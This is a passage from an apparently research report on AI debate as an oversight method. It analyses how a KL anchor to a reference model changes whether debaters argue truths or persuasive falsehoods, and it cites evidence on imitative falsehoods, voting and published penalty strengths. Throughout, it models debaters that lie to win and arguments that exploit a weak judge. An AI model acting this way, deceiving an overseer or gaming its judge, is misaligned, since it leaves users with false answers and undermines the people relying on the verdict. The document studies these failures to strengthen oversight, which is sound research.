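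An unanchored critic would give the rebuttal every time, so exempting the critic from the anchor would fix this case. The hope behind debate is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. That is true here in the usual sense, since the rebuttal exists, the critic can produce it, and the judge usually accepts it. But when β is high, the penalty still makes giving the rebuttal a poor choice for the critic.

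If the first speaker is anchored as well, how often it lies also depends on how often its reference model makes each claim. If the reference makes the true and false claims equally often, the speaker lies 79% of the time at β = 0.1 and about once in 20,000 debates at β = 0.05. If the reference makes the true claim 10,000 times less often than the false one, the speaker still lies about a third of the time at β = 0.05, even though the critic catches nearly every lie.

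This game also has a single equilibrium if the reference gives every move some probability. The critic has one best mix of replies to each claim, and the speaker has one best mix of claims given those replies. The same reasoning works backwards from the last turn of a longer debate, and *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proves uniqueness for multi-turn preference games. Jacob and colleagues left multi-turn games to future work. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, then gave an algorithm that approaches quantal response equilibria in such games at a steady rate.

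Adding the opponent's penalty to a debater's reward makes no difference in a simultaneous game, but it matters in a sequential one, because the first speaker's claim determines which replies the critic needs and so influences the critic's penalty. A speaker that is rewarded for the critic's penalty has an extra reason to tell lies that only an unusual reply can refute. In this example, lying would then be advantageous above a β of about 0.054 instead of 0.084. A developer who uses the zero-sum form of the objective for a sequential debate should therefore leave the opponent's penalty out of each debater's reward.

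### A liar may need rare arguments too

If the debate continues after the rebuttal, the liar needs a defence. Suppose one ingenious defence would raise the false claim's chance of winning from 20% back to 80%, while ordinary defences do nothing. With no anchors, the critic gives the rebuttal, the liar gives the defence, and the false claim wins 80% of the time, more than the truth's 70%.

When both debaters are anchored at β = 0.05 and the ingenious defence has a reference probability of one in a hundred million, the liar uses that defence only about 0.2% of the time. The rebuttal therefore usually succeeds, and the false claim wins only 21% of the time. Anchoring makes honesty the better policy in a debate where it would otherwise have lost.

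The result depends on the defence being rarer than the rebuttal. If both have a reference probability of one in 10,000, the liar would answer the rebuttal with the ingenious defence 94% of the time. The rebuttal would then gain the critic only about 13 points, too little to outweigh its penalty, so the critic would use it about once in 700 debates. The false claim would win 90% of the time.

The penalty for a lie adds up quickly if defending it takes several unusual moves in a row. Three moves that each have a probability of one in 10,000 under the anchor add up to 27.6 nats, or 2.76 units of reward at β = 0.1, which is more than the reward for a guaranteed win. Cross-examination, where one debater questions the other about earlier statements, could force a liar into more of these moves. But an honest speaker defending an unfamiliar truth may need several unusual moves as well, so the anchor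 favours honesty in a long debate only if lies need more of them than truths do.

### A judge who already distrusts unfamiliar arguments

Judges may also give less credit to arguments that surprise them. Unfamiliarity can then count against a true argument twice, in the verdict and in the penalty.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) shows that training with a KL penalty has the same mathematical form as Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference starts with a prior, the probability of each possibility before the evidence, and updates it. In training, the reference supplies the prior, and the factor exp(w/β) acts as the evidence. A prior should be counted only once, but if the judge has already marked an argument down for being unfamiliar, the evidence contains some of the prior, and multiplying by the reference counts it again.

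A simple model shows the size of the effect. Let m(a) be the chance that an argument would win before a judge who ignored familiarity, and suppose the actual judge takes off c for every nat of surprise, ln(1/ρ(a)). Putting this into the log-odds formula shows that truth leads falsehood only when

m(T) − m(F) > (β + c) × ln( ρ(F) / ρ(T) ).

The judge's discount adds to the anchor strength. In the earlier example with three arguments, the truth led when β was between 0.022 and 0.033. If the win chances there describe a judge who ignores familiarity, and the actual judge has a discount of c = 0.01, the range becomes 0.012 to 0.023. Its width stays the same because the judge also marks down the rare exploit. A developer who knew about the discount could lower β to compensate, but one who did not know and set β at 0.028 would get the falsehood more often than the truth. If c is above 0.033, the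 truth never leads, since β cannot go below zero.

People do seem to have a preference of this kind. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the people who rate AI outputs for training systematically favour familiar text, a tendency the paper calls typicality bias.

AI judges often show it too. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that GPT-4 had a stronger preference than expert raters for summaries with low perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns high probability. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), all but one or two of the models tested as judges gave higher ratings to text with lower perplexity. But *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which compared answers in different languages, found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and a judge's preference.

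Familiarity is also hard to separate from quality. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examined why AI judges favour text from their own family of models. Such text was more predictable to them, and adjusting for predictability shrank the measured family preference by 61%. But predictable text may also be better, so the adjustment does not show that familiarity caused the preference.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested whether the training that makes models write more predictably also makes them prefer predictable writing. It used two families of small models, which wrote and judged short stories. Training made the writing clearly more predictable. When asked which of two stories was better, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point in the best estimate, though the data could not rule out an increase of about five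 points on the most different pairs. One family leaned slightly towards predictable stories before this training and the other did not, so the discount may vary a good deal from judge to judge.

The studies of AI judges also measure something other than c. They record the average surprise of each fragment of text, which depends heavily on wording. The anchor's handicap depends on how rarely the reference produces an argument in any wording. An unusual argument in plain language could therefore have low average surprise and still incur a large penalty. These studies make double counting plausible for debate, but they do not give a value for c.

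The second discount would be reasonable if unfamiliar arguments were less likely to be true and the judge had not allowed for it. The Bayesian comparison cannot settle whether this is so, because the reference's probability describes how often people argue something, not how often it is right. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows what goes wrong when the aim is to match people's preferences. In its model of preferences, at β = 1, a policy trained from an even-handed reference gives each of two answers a probability equal to the share of people who prefer it. But if 70% of people prefer an answer that has a probability of only 10% under the reference, the trained policy gives that answer 21%. Replacing the KL divergence with another divergence does not remove this bias.

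### Choosing an answer or defending an assigned one

In the Google DeepMind setup, Alice chooses her own answer, so an anchor would affect what she claims. If the true answer and its supporting argument are unlikely under the reference model, she may claim a false answer, which the user then receives.

Other debates assign the sides, as in the experiment with handwritten digits. An anchor there can change how the debaters argue but not what they claim. The useful output is the judge's verdict.

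Assigning debaters their answers can reduce the penalty for arguing soundly for the truth. Suppose the reference model gives the true answer once in a thousand attempts, and makes the sound argument in one in a thousand of those cases. If a debater chooses its own answer, its penalty depends on the combined probability of one in a million. Assigning it the true answer leaves only the one-in-a-thousand probability of the argument, provided that the developer measures the penalty against a reference model with the same assignment. At β = 0.1, the penalty for always using the sound argument then falls from 1.38 to 0.69.

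That can still be enough to lose the debate. Suppose the sound argument wins 80% of the time against the assigned liar, and the usual weak argument for the true answer wins 40%. At β = 0.1, the honest debater uses the sound argument only 5% of the time, and the judge is right in 42% of debates. At β = 0.05, it uses the sound argument 75% of the time, and the judge is right in 70%. At β = 0.025, the judge is right in almost 80%, the maximum possible with this argument.

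Anchoring the liar may offset some of this by discouraging rare tricks. But if the liar's best argument is already familiar, as a plausible falsehood is by definition, the liar loses very little, and anchoring mainly weakens the honest side. The true answer does at least reach the judge in every debate, which is not guaranteed in the anchored equilibrium where both debaters choose their answers.

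## Are true arguments less probable than persuasive falsehoods under a human-level model?

The handicaps calculated so far use invented ratios, often assuming that the truth is 10,000 times rarer than its rival falsehood. Nobody appears to have published that ratio for whole arguments. But several studies have recorded how often models give true and false answers, and a model that rarely gives the true answer can't often give a sound argument for it.

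### Falsehoods copied from people

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model tested answered "You smash a mirror", and the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

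They call the second kind of reply an imitative falsehood, a false statement that is likely given the text the model learned from. In this report, a plausible falsehood must also persuade a judge, which the benchmark does not test.

The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged careful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, against 94% for a human participant who could use the internet. But "no comment" counts as truthful, and a debater has to take a position. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, while 42% were false and informative, so two-thirds of its informative answers were false. For the human, the figures were 87% and 6%.

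Larger models generally did worse. The largest in one family was 17% less truthful than a model a sixtieth of its size. Lin and colleagues suspected that larger models are better at imitating human text, including its misconceptions. To test whether odd phrasing was to blame, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. The larger models did better on those versions.

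A second test comes closer to measuring the ratio that matters for the anchor. The researchers computed how likely each model was to write prepared true and false answers. No model did significantly better than guessing, and most did worse. However, the test uses fixed wordings, while an argument's reference probability is the sum over all its possible wordings.

The benchmark shows that imitative falsehoods exist on many topics, but it doesn't measure how often questions in general elicit them. The researchers arrived at 437 of the questions by discarding those that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, and they wrote the other 380 with that experience in mind.

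The human score also shows that the phrase "human-level model" is ambiguous. A reference model that wrote like the average web page would often repeat the misconceptions, while one that wrote like the participant, who had a search engine and about two minutes per question, would nearly always favour the truth.

### How well the result has held up

The trend with size has not lasted. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 post by the benchmark's creators, reports that the most capable models now often score highest, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human level. Scores seem to improve with size even among base models, which have learned only to predict text. But base models still score well below chat models of similar general ability, so much of the improvement comes from later training and is lost when debaters are anchored to a purely imitative model.

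Critics have found that models can get many of TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions right without seeing the questions. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the old version with the question hidden. The benchmark's creators then released a version with one true and one false answer per question. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, scored 68.9% on that version with a classifier that uses only six surface features, such as length and hedging. The most useful feature was the number of negations, since the true answer to a question about a myth often denies something. They also cite Chandak and colleagues, who trained a small language model to score 83% without showing it the questions.

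These shortcuts make recent multiple-choice scores hard to interpret, but they do not affect the 2021 result, which came from full-sentence answers that people rated. *HalluLens* (2025) points out that some of the reference answers are wrong or out of date, which does affect the 2021 result. However, when Lin and colleagues had two outsiders check samples of the questions, the outsiders disagreed with only 6 to 7% of the reference answers, far too few to explain a gap between 58% and 94%.

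### Errors that nobody taught the model

A model can also produce plausible errors when its training text contains none. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves this using a test in which a model must sort valid statements from random errors. Any language model can take the test by marking as valid every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. The paper shows that the rate at which a model writes errors is at least about twice the rate at which it misclassifies statements on the test, less some correction terms. So a model that cannot tell true statements from false ones will write false ones.

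"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses birthdays as its main example of facts that no pattern predicts. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

For an anchored debater, many individually unlikely errors can together outweigh the truth. Suppose the reference model has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its guesses evenly over the year. The 364 wrong dates together are then 364 times as likely as the right one. If the wrong dates all win equally often, the log-odds formula can treat them as one argument with their combined probability. At β = 0.05, the right date needs a win gap of about 29 points before the debater claims it as often as all the wrong dates combined.

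However, debate is meant for questions that reasoning can settle, where the statistical argument is weaker. Kalai and Vempala (2023) note in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that the argument gives no reason to expect errors on systematic facts, such as arithmetic, or on facts that the training text repeats. Models still make reasoning errors for other reasons. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time. DeepSeek-R1, which works through the letters one by one, reliably finds the single D. Anchoring a debater to DeepSeek-V3 would penalise the right answer heavily, but anchoring it to DeepSeek-R1 would hardly penalise that answer.

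### Counting truths that lose the vote

Researchers can measure this more directly on questions with known answers. They can ask a model each question many times and find the questions where its most frequent answer is wrong but the right one sometimes appears. On these questions, the true answer is less probable than at least one false answer. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) supports this inference by proving that, as the number of independent samples grows, a vote between a true and a false answer settles on whichever answer the model is more likely to give.

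Researchers often publish the two numbers this requires. One is the accuracy of the majority vote. The other is pass@k, the share of questions on which at least one of k samples is right. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, report both for three open reasoning models on 150 competition mathematics questions, with 16 samples per question. Subtracting one from the other splits the cases as follows:

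| Result of 16 samples | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The most frequent answer is right | 78.4% |
| The most frequent answer is wrong, but the right one appears | 9.3% |
| The right answer never appears | 12.3% |

In the middle row, the truth is less common than a falsehood, but not by much. An answer that appears at all in 16 samples is outnumbered by at most 15 to 1 in that sample. At β = 0.05, offsetting odds of 15 to 1 takes a win gap of 14 points in the truth's favour, which a competent judge could plausibly produce.

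The bottom row could include much larger handicaps, or hardly any. A model that gives the right answer 5% of the time will miss it in all 16 samples 44% of the time, and one that gives it 0.1% of the time will do so 98% of the time. Sixteen samples can't distinguish these cases, where the anchor's effect differs most. Measuring a ratio of 1 to 1,000 would take thousands of samples per question.

Results are worse with harder questions and weaker models. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 hard science problems. Voting lowered accuracy on 57% of the problems for one model and 66% for the other. This can happen only when a model sometimes finds the right answer, and in most such cases it must give some wrong answer more often. Average accuracy still rose slightly with voting, from 34% to 37% and from 27% to 31%, because accuracy improved a lot on a few problems.

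Even there, the falsehood may typically be only modestly more probable than the truth. Suppose a model gives the true answer a quarter of the time and a single false answer the rest. If the true answer wins ten percentage points more often, training at β = 0.05 shifts its odds from 1:3 to about 2.5:1. So the premise often holds on hard questions, but in a mild form that training can correct. Nobody has measured how common the severe form is.

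The wrong answers seem systematic rather than random. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) studied planning tasks and found that one model repeated its wrong majority answer in a second run in 24 of 25 cases. When another model generated plans in a different way, only 5 of 22 wrong winning answers stayed the same. Reference probabilities therefore depend both on the reference model and on how the developer prompts and samples it.

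These counts have two other weaknesses as evidence about debate. They pool all the arguments for an answer, so a model that reaches the right number by bad reasoning gets full credit. They also don't measure how persuasive the arguments are. A wrong answer that wins the vote might fail at the first objection, and the judge would then strongly favour the truth. A proper test would record, for the same questions, how often the reference model makes each argument and how often each argument wins.

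### Famous puzzles with a detail changed

A truth can become rare because a well-known answer crowds it out, and altered puzzles isolate this effect. The random-host version of the Monty Hall problem is one example. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) built 30 pairs of original and altered riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so nothing needs explaining.

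Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 84.9% of the original riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones. In about nine in ten errors on the altered riddles, the model invented a trick that was not there. The more of an original riddle a model could recite, the better it did on the original and the worse it did on the altered version, which is good evidence that familiar text was displacing the right answer.

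None of the models used an extended reasoning mode, so the results may overstate the problem for models that think at length before answering. The results also varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro took most of the altered riddles literally, while every other model looked for a trick in more than a third of its attempts.

Other puzzle collections show the same drop. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, made 149 variants of 25 logic puzzles, and eleven models that had been nearly perfect on the originals did worse than people on the variants. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) made trivially easy versions of 97 famous puzzles, and every model it tested did much better on the hard originals.

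People showed the opposite pattern on the riddles. The 100 participants in the study by Fascendini and colleagues solved 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered ones, because the literal answer comes naturally. An anchor to a model trained on web text would penalise "Monday is three days after Friday", which almost anyone would say, whereas an anchor to a model of how ordinary people reason would penalise the answer about the horse.

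A text-trained anchor suppresses whatever is rare in similar text, including some common sense, so "true but unintuitive" is a slightly inaccurate description of what it suppresses.

### When plausibility is a good guide

Most of the plausible claims people hear are true. This is the argument for keeping the anchor as it is, because if familiar arguments are usually right, a debater should need a good reason to depart from them.

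Korbak and Perez compare anchoring with Bayesian inference. In that comparison, the anchored debater weighs the reference odds and the evidence correctly if the reference odds match the real chance that each answer is true and the factor exp(win gap/β) matches the real strength of the evidence.

Both conditions are hard to meet, as an example of the second shows. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time and has given ten independent verdicts, eight for one answer and two for the other. Each verdict multiplies or divides the odds by 4, so together they favour the first answer by 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1. The gap in win rates is 60 points, so β must be about 0.07 for the anchored debater to give the evidence the same weight. After a hundred verdicts with the same 80–20 split, β must be about 0.007. The right β therefore depends on how much independent evidence is behind the win rate, but the developer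 fixes β in advance. Counting verdicts doesn't settle the matter either, because a judge who repeats the same mistake adds less evidence than independent verdicts would. Korbak and Perez concede that their view offers little guidance on choosing such settings.

The first condition has some support. Kalai and colleagues reproduce measurements from OpenAI in which GPT-4, before reinforcement learning, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning that answers it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. Calibration tightly limits how often a true answer can be far less probable than a false one. If a calibrated reference model gives one of two possible answers 1,000 times the probability of the other, the more probable answer is wrong only once in 1,001 such questions.

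But calibration is an average over a set of questions, and it can fail badly on a subset. The TruthfulQA questions are such a subset, because people chose them to target misconceptions. The proof that base models tend to be calibrated is also about how well they match their training text, and a model that matched it perfectly would still be wrong where the text is wrong.

### A mixture of questions

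An example with invented numbers shows how much the result depends on the subset of questions. Under the reference model, the truth is 10 times as probable as the falsehood on ordinary questions, but the falsehood is 1,000 times as probable as the truth on counterintuitive ones. On both kinds, the truth wins ten percentage points more often than the falsehood, and β is 0.05.

The win gap multiplies the odds of truth by exp(0.1/0.05), or about 7.4. On ordinary questions the odds rise to 74 to 1, and the debater argues the truth about 99% of the time. On counterintuitive questions they rise only to about 1 to 135, and it argues the truth less than 1% of the time. The averages are:

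| Debater | 5% of questions counterintuitive | 50% counterintuitive |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model, untrained | 86% | 46% |
| Anchored at β = 0.05 | 94% | 50% |
| Anchored at β = 0.01 | 99.8% | 98% |

With the anchor at β = 0.05, the system fails almost every time on 5% of questions, but this doesn't show in the first column. Training has removed most of the reference's errors, and the score is a respectable 94%. A developer who tested the system on a broad set of questions would probably be satisfied and would have no sign of these failures.

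The weaker anchor looks better everywhere because the example assumes a judge who always leans towards the truth. If the judge instead leaned ten points towards the falsehood on ordinary questions, the debater would argue the truth on them 57% of the time at β = 0.05, but only about once in 2,000 debates at β = 0.01.

### Is debate most needed where intuition fails?

A developer who wants answers to ordinary questions doesn't need debate. In the example, asking the untrained reference many times and taking the most frequent answer gives the truth on every ordinary question and the falsehood on every counterintuitive one. If 5% of questions are counterintuitive, that is 95% accuracy, slightly better than a single answer from the debater anchored at β = 0.05. Voting over the anchored debater's answers also gives 95%, with the same questions right, so training only reduces the number of samples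 needed.

Unless training reverses the reference model's preference, debate will not find answers that voting cannot. The right-hand column of the table and performance on the counterintuitive questions alone therefore matter more than the left-hand column.

This may not settle the matter, for three reasons. First, debate may be useful even when it doesn't change the answer. A user who can't tell ordinary questions from counterintuitive ones may want to see the common answer withstand criticism. But that benefit depends on the critic, and an anchored critic may overlook the rare rebuttal that would show the common answer is wrong.

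Some questions are hard for people to check even though they aren't counterintuitive. A long program or legal contract may take weeks to read, though its flaw is obvious once someone points it out. The reference model may find such flaws often, in which case anchoring to it does little harm. Irving and colleagues proposed debate largely for questions like these. How often the true arguments on these questions are rare is an empirical matter, and mathematics contests and riddles are a poor guide to it.

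The third reason is that where intuition fails, it may mislead the judge too, and the win gap may then be zero or negative. In that case, weakening the anchor would not help the true argument win. The anchor makes a true argument lose only if the judge would have accepted it, so the harm is limited to arguments that people seldom think of but recognise as right when they hear them. Mathematics and puzzles have many such arguments, and TruthfulQA probably does too, since the human participant got nearly everything right after looking things up.

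Departing from the common answer can also introduce errors. Ma and Zhang tried replacing a model's majority vote whenever enough of eight further attempts agreed on a different answer. When a less accurate model made those attempts and five or six had to agree, the replacements changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, though the effect on accuracy was too small to establish its direction. More reasoning by the same model rarely changed the vote.

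Switching answers worked better when the model wrote programs to solve the problem. When at least six of eight programs returned the same new answer, switching to it corrected 2.6 wrong votes per hundred cases and spoiled no correct ones. This fits the idea that overturning a common answer takes a different kind of evidence, some of which a debate is supposed to supply. How large an advantage the debater needs depends on the strength of the anchor, β. If the truth is 1,000 times rarer than its rival, its win rate must be 35 points higher than the rival's at β = 0.05 and 7 points higher at β = 0.01.

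## Are the anchors used in practice strong enough to matter?

If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, a truth 10,000 times rarer than its rival falsehood needs a win rate higher by 9.2 × β to offset the anchor. That is 92 percentage points at β = 0.1 but only 0.9 points at β = 0.001. Developers have used values of β across this whole range, but with rewards on different scales, so the published values need converting to a common scale before they can be compared.

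### Strengths in published training runs

Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the rewards so that texts from the reference model averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1. They set β to 0.1 when training a model to summarise news articles, and to 0.03 for Reddit posts. In two other tasks, they set a target divergence instead, adjusting β during training to keep the model 6 or 10 nats from the reference over a 24-token continuation.

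OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, with a β of 0.02, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). In that paper, the difference between two answers' rewards is the log-odds that a person would prefer one answer to the other. Anthropic used the same kind of reward with a β of 0.001. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, which keeps the whole penalty below 0.1, and says the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

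*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of training methods, settled on a penalty coefficient of 0.05, or 0.0325 with larger reward models. Weakening the penalty improved results with the larger reward models but not with the smaller ones, which fits earlier evidence that better reward models are harder to exploit. A debate developer who followed this practice would weaken the anchor as the judge improved.

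Many developers of more recent reasoning models, which train on problems whose answers a program can check, have dropped the KL penalty. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) followed two earlier projects, DAPO and Oat-Zero, in leaving it out when comparing six training algorithms, and tested a β of 0.001 separately. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) reports that Prime-RL, a popular training library, seems to have removed its KL penalty. The paper's own experiments covered β values from 0.05 to 1, and 0.005 for asynchronous training, in which a model learns from text that older versions of it wrote.

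The last column below gives the advantage a truth would need over a falsehood 10,000 times as probable under the reference.

| Training run | Reward | β | Advantage needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, 2019 | Standardised score | 0.1 | 0.92 standard deviations |
| Reddit summaries, 2019 | Standardised score | 0.03 | 0.28 standard deviations |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Log-odds of preference | 0.02 | 0.18 (preferred 54.6% of the time) |
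| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | Log-odds of preference | 0.001 | 0.009 (preferred 50.2% of the time) |
| *Unpacking DPO and PPO* | Reward-model score | 0.0325–0.05 | 0.30–0.46 units of score |
| Yue and colleagues, separate test | 1 or 0 | 0.001 | 0.9 points |
| Shah and colleagues, asynchronous | 1 or 0 | 0.005 | 4.6 points |
| Shah and colleagues, main runs | 1 or 0 | 0.05–1 | 46 points to impossible |

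The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the reward. With InstructGPT's reward and β = 0.02, the truth draws level with the falsehood if people prefer it in 54.6% of direct comparisons. If a developer used the same β in a debate where a win is worth 1 and both debaters choose their answers, the judge would have to side with the truth 68% of the time. Standardising the rewards weakens the anchor. In an evenly matched debate the standard deviation of the reward is 0.5, so standardising doubles the difference between winning and losing, and a β of 0.1 acts like 0.05.

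The anchor's strength also depends on whether the code sums the penalty over the tokens or averages it. Ziegler and colleagues, InstructGPT and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* all used a sum, as the formulas here assume. If a program averaged the penalty over a 500-token argument but did not divide the reward, a nominal β of 0.1 would act like 0.0002, and the 92-point handicap would shrink to 0.2 points. Shah and colleagues divided the whole objective by the number of tokens in the batch, which shrinks the reward and the penalty equally and so leaves their balance unchanged.

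### Which strengths could decide a debate?

When a win is worth 1, an anchor (β) of 0.05 or more would decide most debates against a truth this rare. If both debaters choose their answers, the truth's advantage cannot exceed 50 percentage points, so above a β of 0.054 the truth remains the less common answer even with a flawless judge. Between 0.01 and 0.05, the result depends on whether the judge favours the truth by a large enough margin, which rises from 9 points to 46 over that range. At 0.001, the penalty matters only when the two answers would win almost equally often. The margin needed is then 0.9 points, and a developer would need thousands of debates to detect a difference in win rates that small.

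Such a weak penalty does little to restrain the debater either. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves that no fixed KL penalty can keep a model's strategies varied once the best strategy's lead in reward, divided by β, passes a certain threshold. Under the log-odds formula with β = 0.001, an argument that starts out 10,000 times rarer than its only rival needs a lead of just 1.4 points to end up with 99% of the probability. In the paper's experiments, models trained with a KL penalty also suffered the sudden late drop in accuracy that the paper sets out to explain.

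A developer who copies the settings of a current reasoning model will therefore get debaters with almost no anchor, so the penalty will hardly disadvantage the truth. The worry applies to a developer who deliberately sets a strong anchor to keep arguments human-like. There is a reason to set one, because in the earlier example with three arguments, the truth stayed ahead of the judge exploit only when β was at least 0.022, more than twenty times the value that Yue and colleagues tested.

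### When the code does not match the formula

A developer can't compute the KL divergence exactly, because the sum runs over every possible text, so training programs estimate it from texts the model has just written. Shah and colleagues studied the two most common estimators, K1 and K3. Both use r, the reference model's probability of a token divided by the trained model's. K1 adds up −ln r over the tokens, while K3 adds up r − 1 − ln r and varies less from one sample to the next.

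Both estimators are right on average, but training also depends on how the divergence changes as the model changes. It changes for two reasons: the model gives a new probability to any given text, and it writes different texts. Subtracting the estimate from the reward accounts for only the second effect, while putting it in the loss, the quantity that training directly minimises, accounts for only the first. For K1 the first effect averages out to zero, so K1 works correctly in the reward but does nothing useful in the loss.

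| Estimator and place | What training penalises, on average | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | The intended divergence | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Nothing | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | The intended divergence minus a reversed one | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | A reversed divergence, token by token | Stable |

GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek-R1's developers used, includes the last version. This version reverses the order of the two distributions at each token, so it penalises a model for giving low probability to tokens that the reference often produces.

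Shah and colleagues did not examine what this does to rare arguments, but a simple case can be solved by hand. Suppose a single early token settles which argument the debater makes, and the reference picks the falsehood 9,999 times in 10,000. The truth wins 80% of the time and the falsehood 50%, and β is 0.1. The intended penalty leaves the truth with 0.2% of the debater's output. Under the reversed penalty, the best probability for each argument a is

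β × ρ(a) / (λ − w(a)),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The truth's share is then 67%.

When the truth is rare and its win gap is larger than β, its share under the reversed penalty is close to 1 − β / (win gap), which barely depends on how rare it is. The reversed penalty guarantees the familiar argument a minimum share but adds almost no penalty for the rare one. Unfortunately, a judge exploit benefits in the same way. An exploit that won 95% of the time, compared with 50% for the falsehood, would take about 78% of the output, however rare it was under the reference.

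A β from a GRPO recipe therefore can't simply go into the log-odds formula, and the conversions in the first table hold only where the code implements the intended penalty. Shah and colleagues also got better results with the intended penalty (K1 in the reward) than with K3 in the loss when they trained two models, of seven and eight billion parameters, on mathematics problems. At β = 0.05, accuracy was a relative 6% higher on mathematics tests and 19% higher on science questions for one model, and 16% and 4% higher for the other. A larger β lowered accuracy with either method. But both methods prevented instability that appeared in asynchronous training without a penalty, so some developers may have a practical reason to keep one.

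### Training also starts from the reference

Training usually begins from the reference model, so an argument that is rare under that model is also rarely sampled, whatever the value of β. Yue and colleagues sampled eight answers per problem at each training step. At that rate, an argument with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear about once every 1,250 times the question was used in training.

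Even then, the first success doesn't change much. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* derives the speed of learning in an idealised model without sampling noise. Let p be an argument's current probability and a the amount by which its reward exceeds the debater's average. The log-odds of truth against falsehood then change at the rate

p(T) × a(T) − p(F) × a(F).

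The training update to each argument is multiplied by that argument's probability. If a truth wins 80% of the time, a falsehood wins 50%, and the two start out equally common, the truth gains on the falsehood at a rate of 0.15. If the truth starts at one in 10,000, the rate is 0.00006, which is 2,500 times slower. A truth that starts ten times rarer takes roughly ten times as long to become common.

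A training run of limited length therefore favours familiar arguments much as an anchor does. It also delays judge exploits if they are rarer than the truth.

### Can training go beyond its starting model?

Researchers disagree about how much this limits reinforcement learning. In their 2022 paper, Anthropic researchers asked whether training teaches a model new skills or only concentrates it on some of its existing behaviours. The reward in their experiments rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, a pattern they compared to picking the best of many samples from the original model.

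Yue and colleagues compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning, giving them many attempts at each of a set of mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. On a harder one, the base model could also solve almost every problem that the trained model could.

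Lucky guesses could inflate such figures, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. Of the 25 such problems that the base model solved on one benchmark, 24 had at least one sound solution. The narrowing also occurred during a run with no KL penalty. Accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share that the model could solve within 256 attempts fell. The equivalent in debate would be some correct arguments becoming rarer during training even though the reward favoured them and no anchor held them back.

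One test by Yue and colleagues, at a single penalty strength, suggests that a weak KL term is a poor way to keep rare solutions available. Adding a penalty for moving away from the base model, with β = 0.001, hardly changed accuracy on a single attempt, but the model solved far fewer problems within 128 attempts. This doesn't fit the simple theory that such a penalty should preserve the base model's range of solutions.

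The main reply is that such runs were too short. The ProRL project (2025) trained for much longer, and *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) recounts evidence that prolonged training can reach new regions. It proposes that training has two stages. The first mostly reinforces good choices the model already makes often. Once those have stabilised, updates can shift towards initially rare choices with more potential. This agrees with the slow climb in the idealised model and would reconcile the two sets of results.

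A second reply comes from maze experiments in *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), which tested a model that works with images and text. On mazes with at least two turns, the base model found no valid route in up to 512 attempts. After training, it solved about 10% of the two-turn mazes. The paper concludes that the base model had no valid solutions, but 512 attempts can't establish that. Even across a hundred mazes, 512 attempts at each would probably miss a route with a one-in-a-million probability. A rise from that level to 10% would still be impressive, and training probably achieved it through easier mazes.

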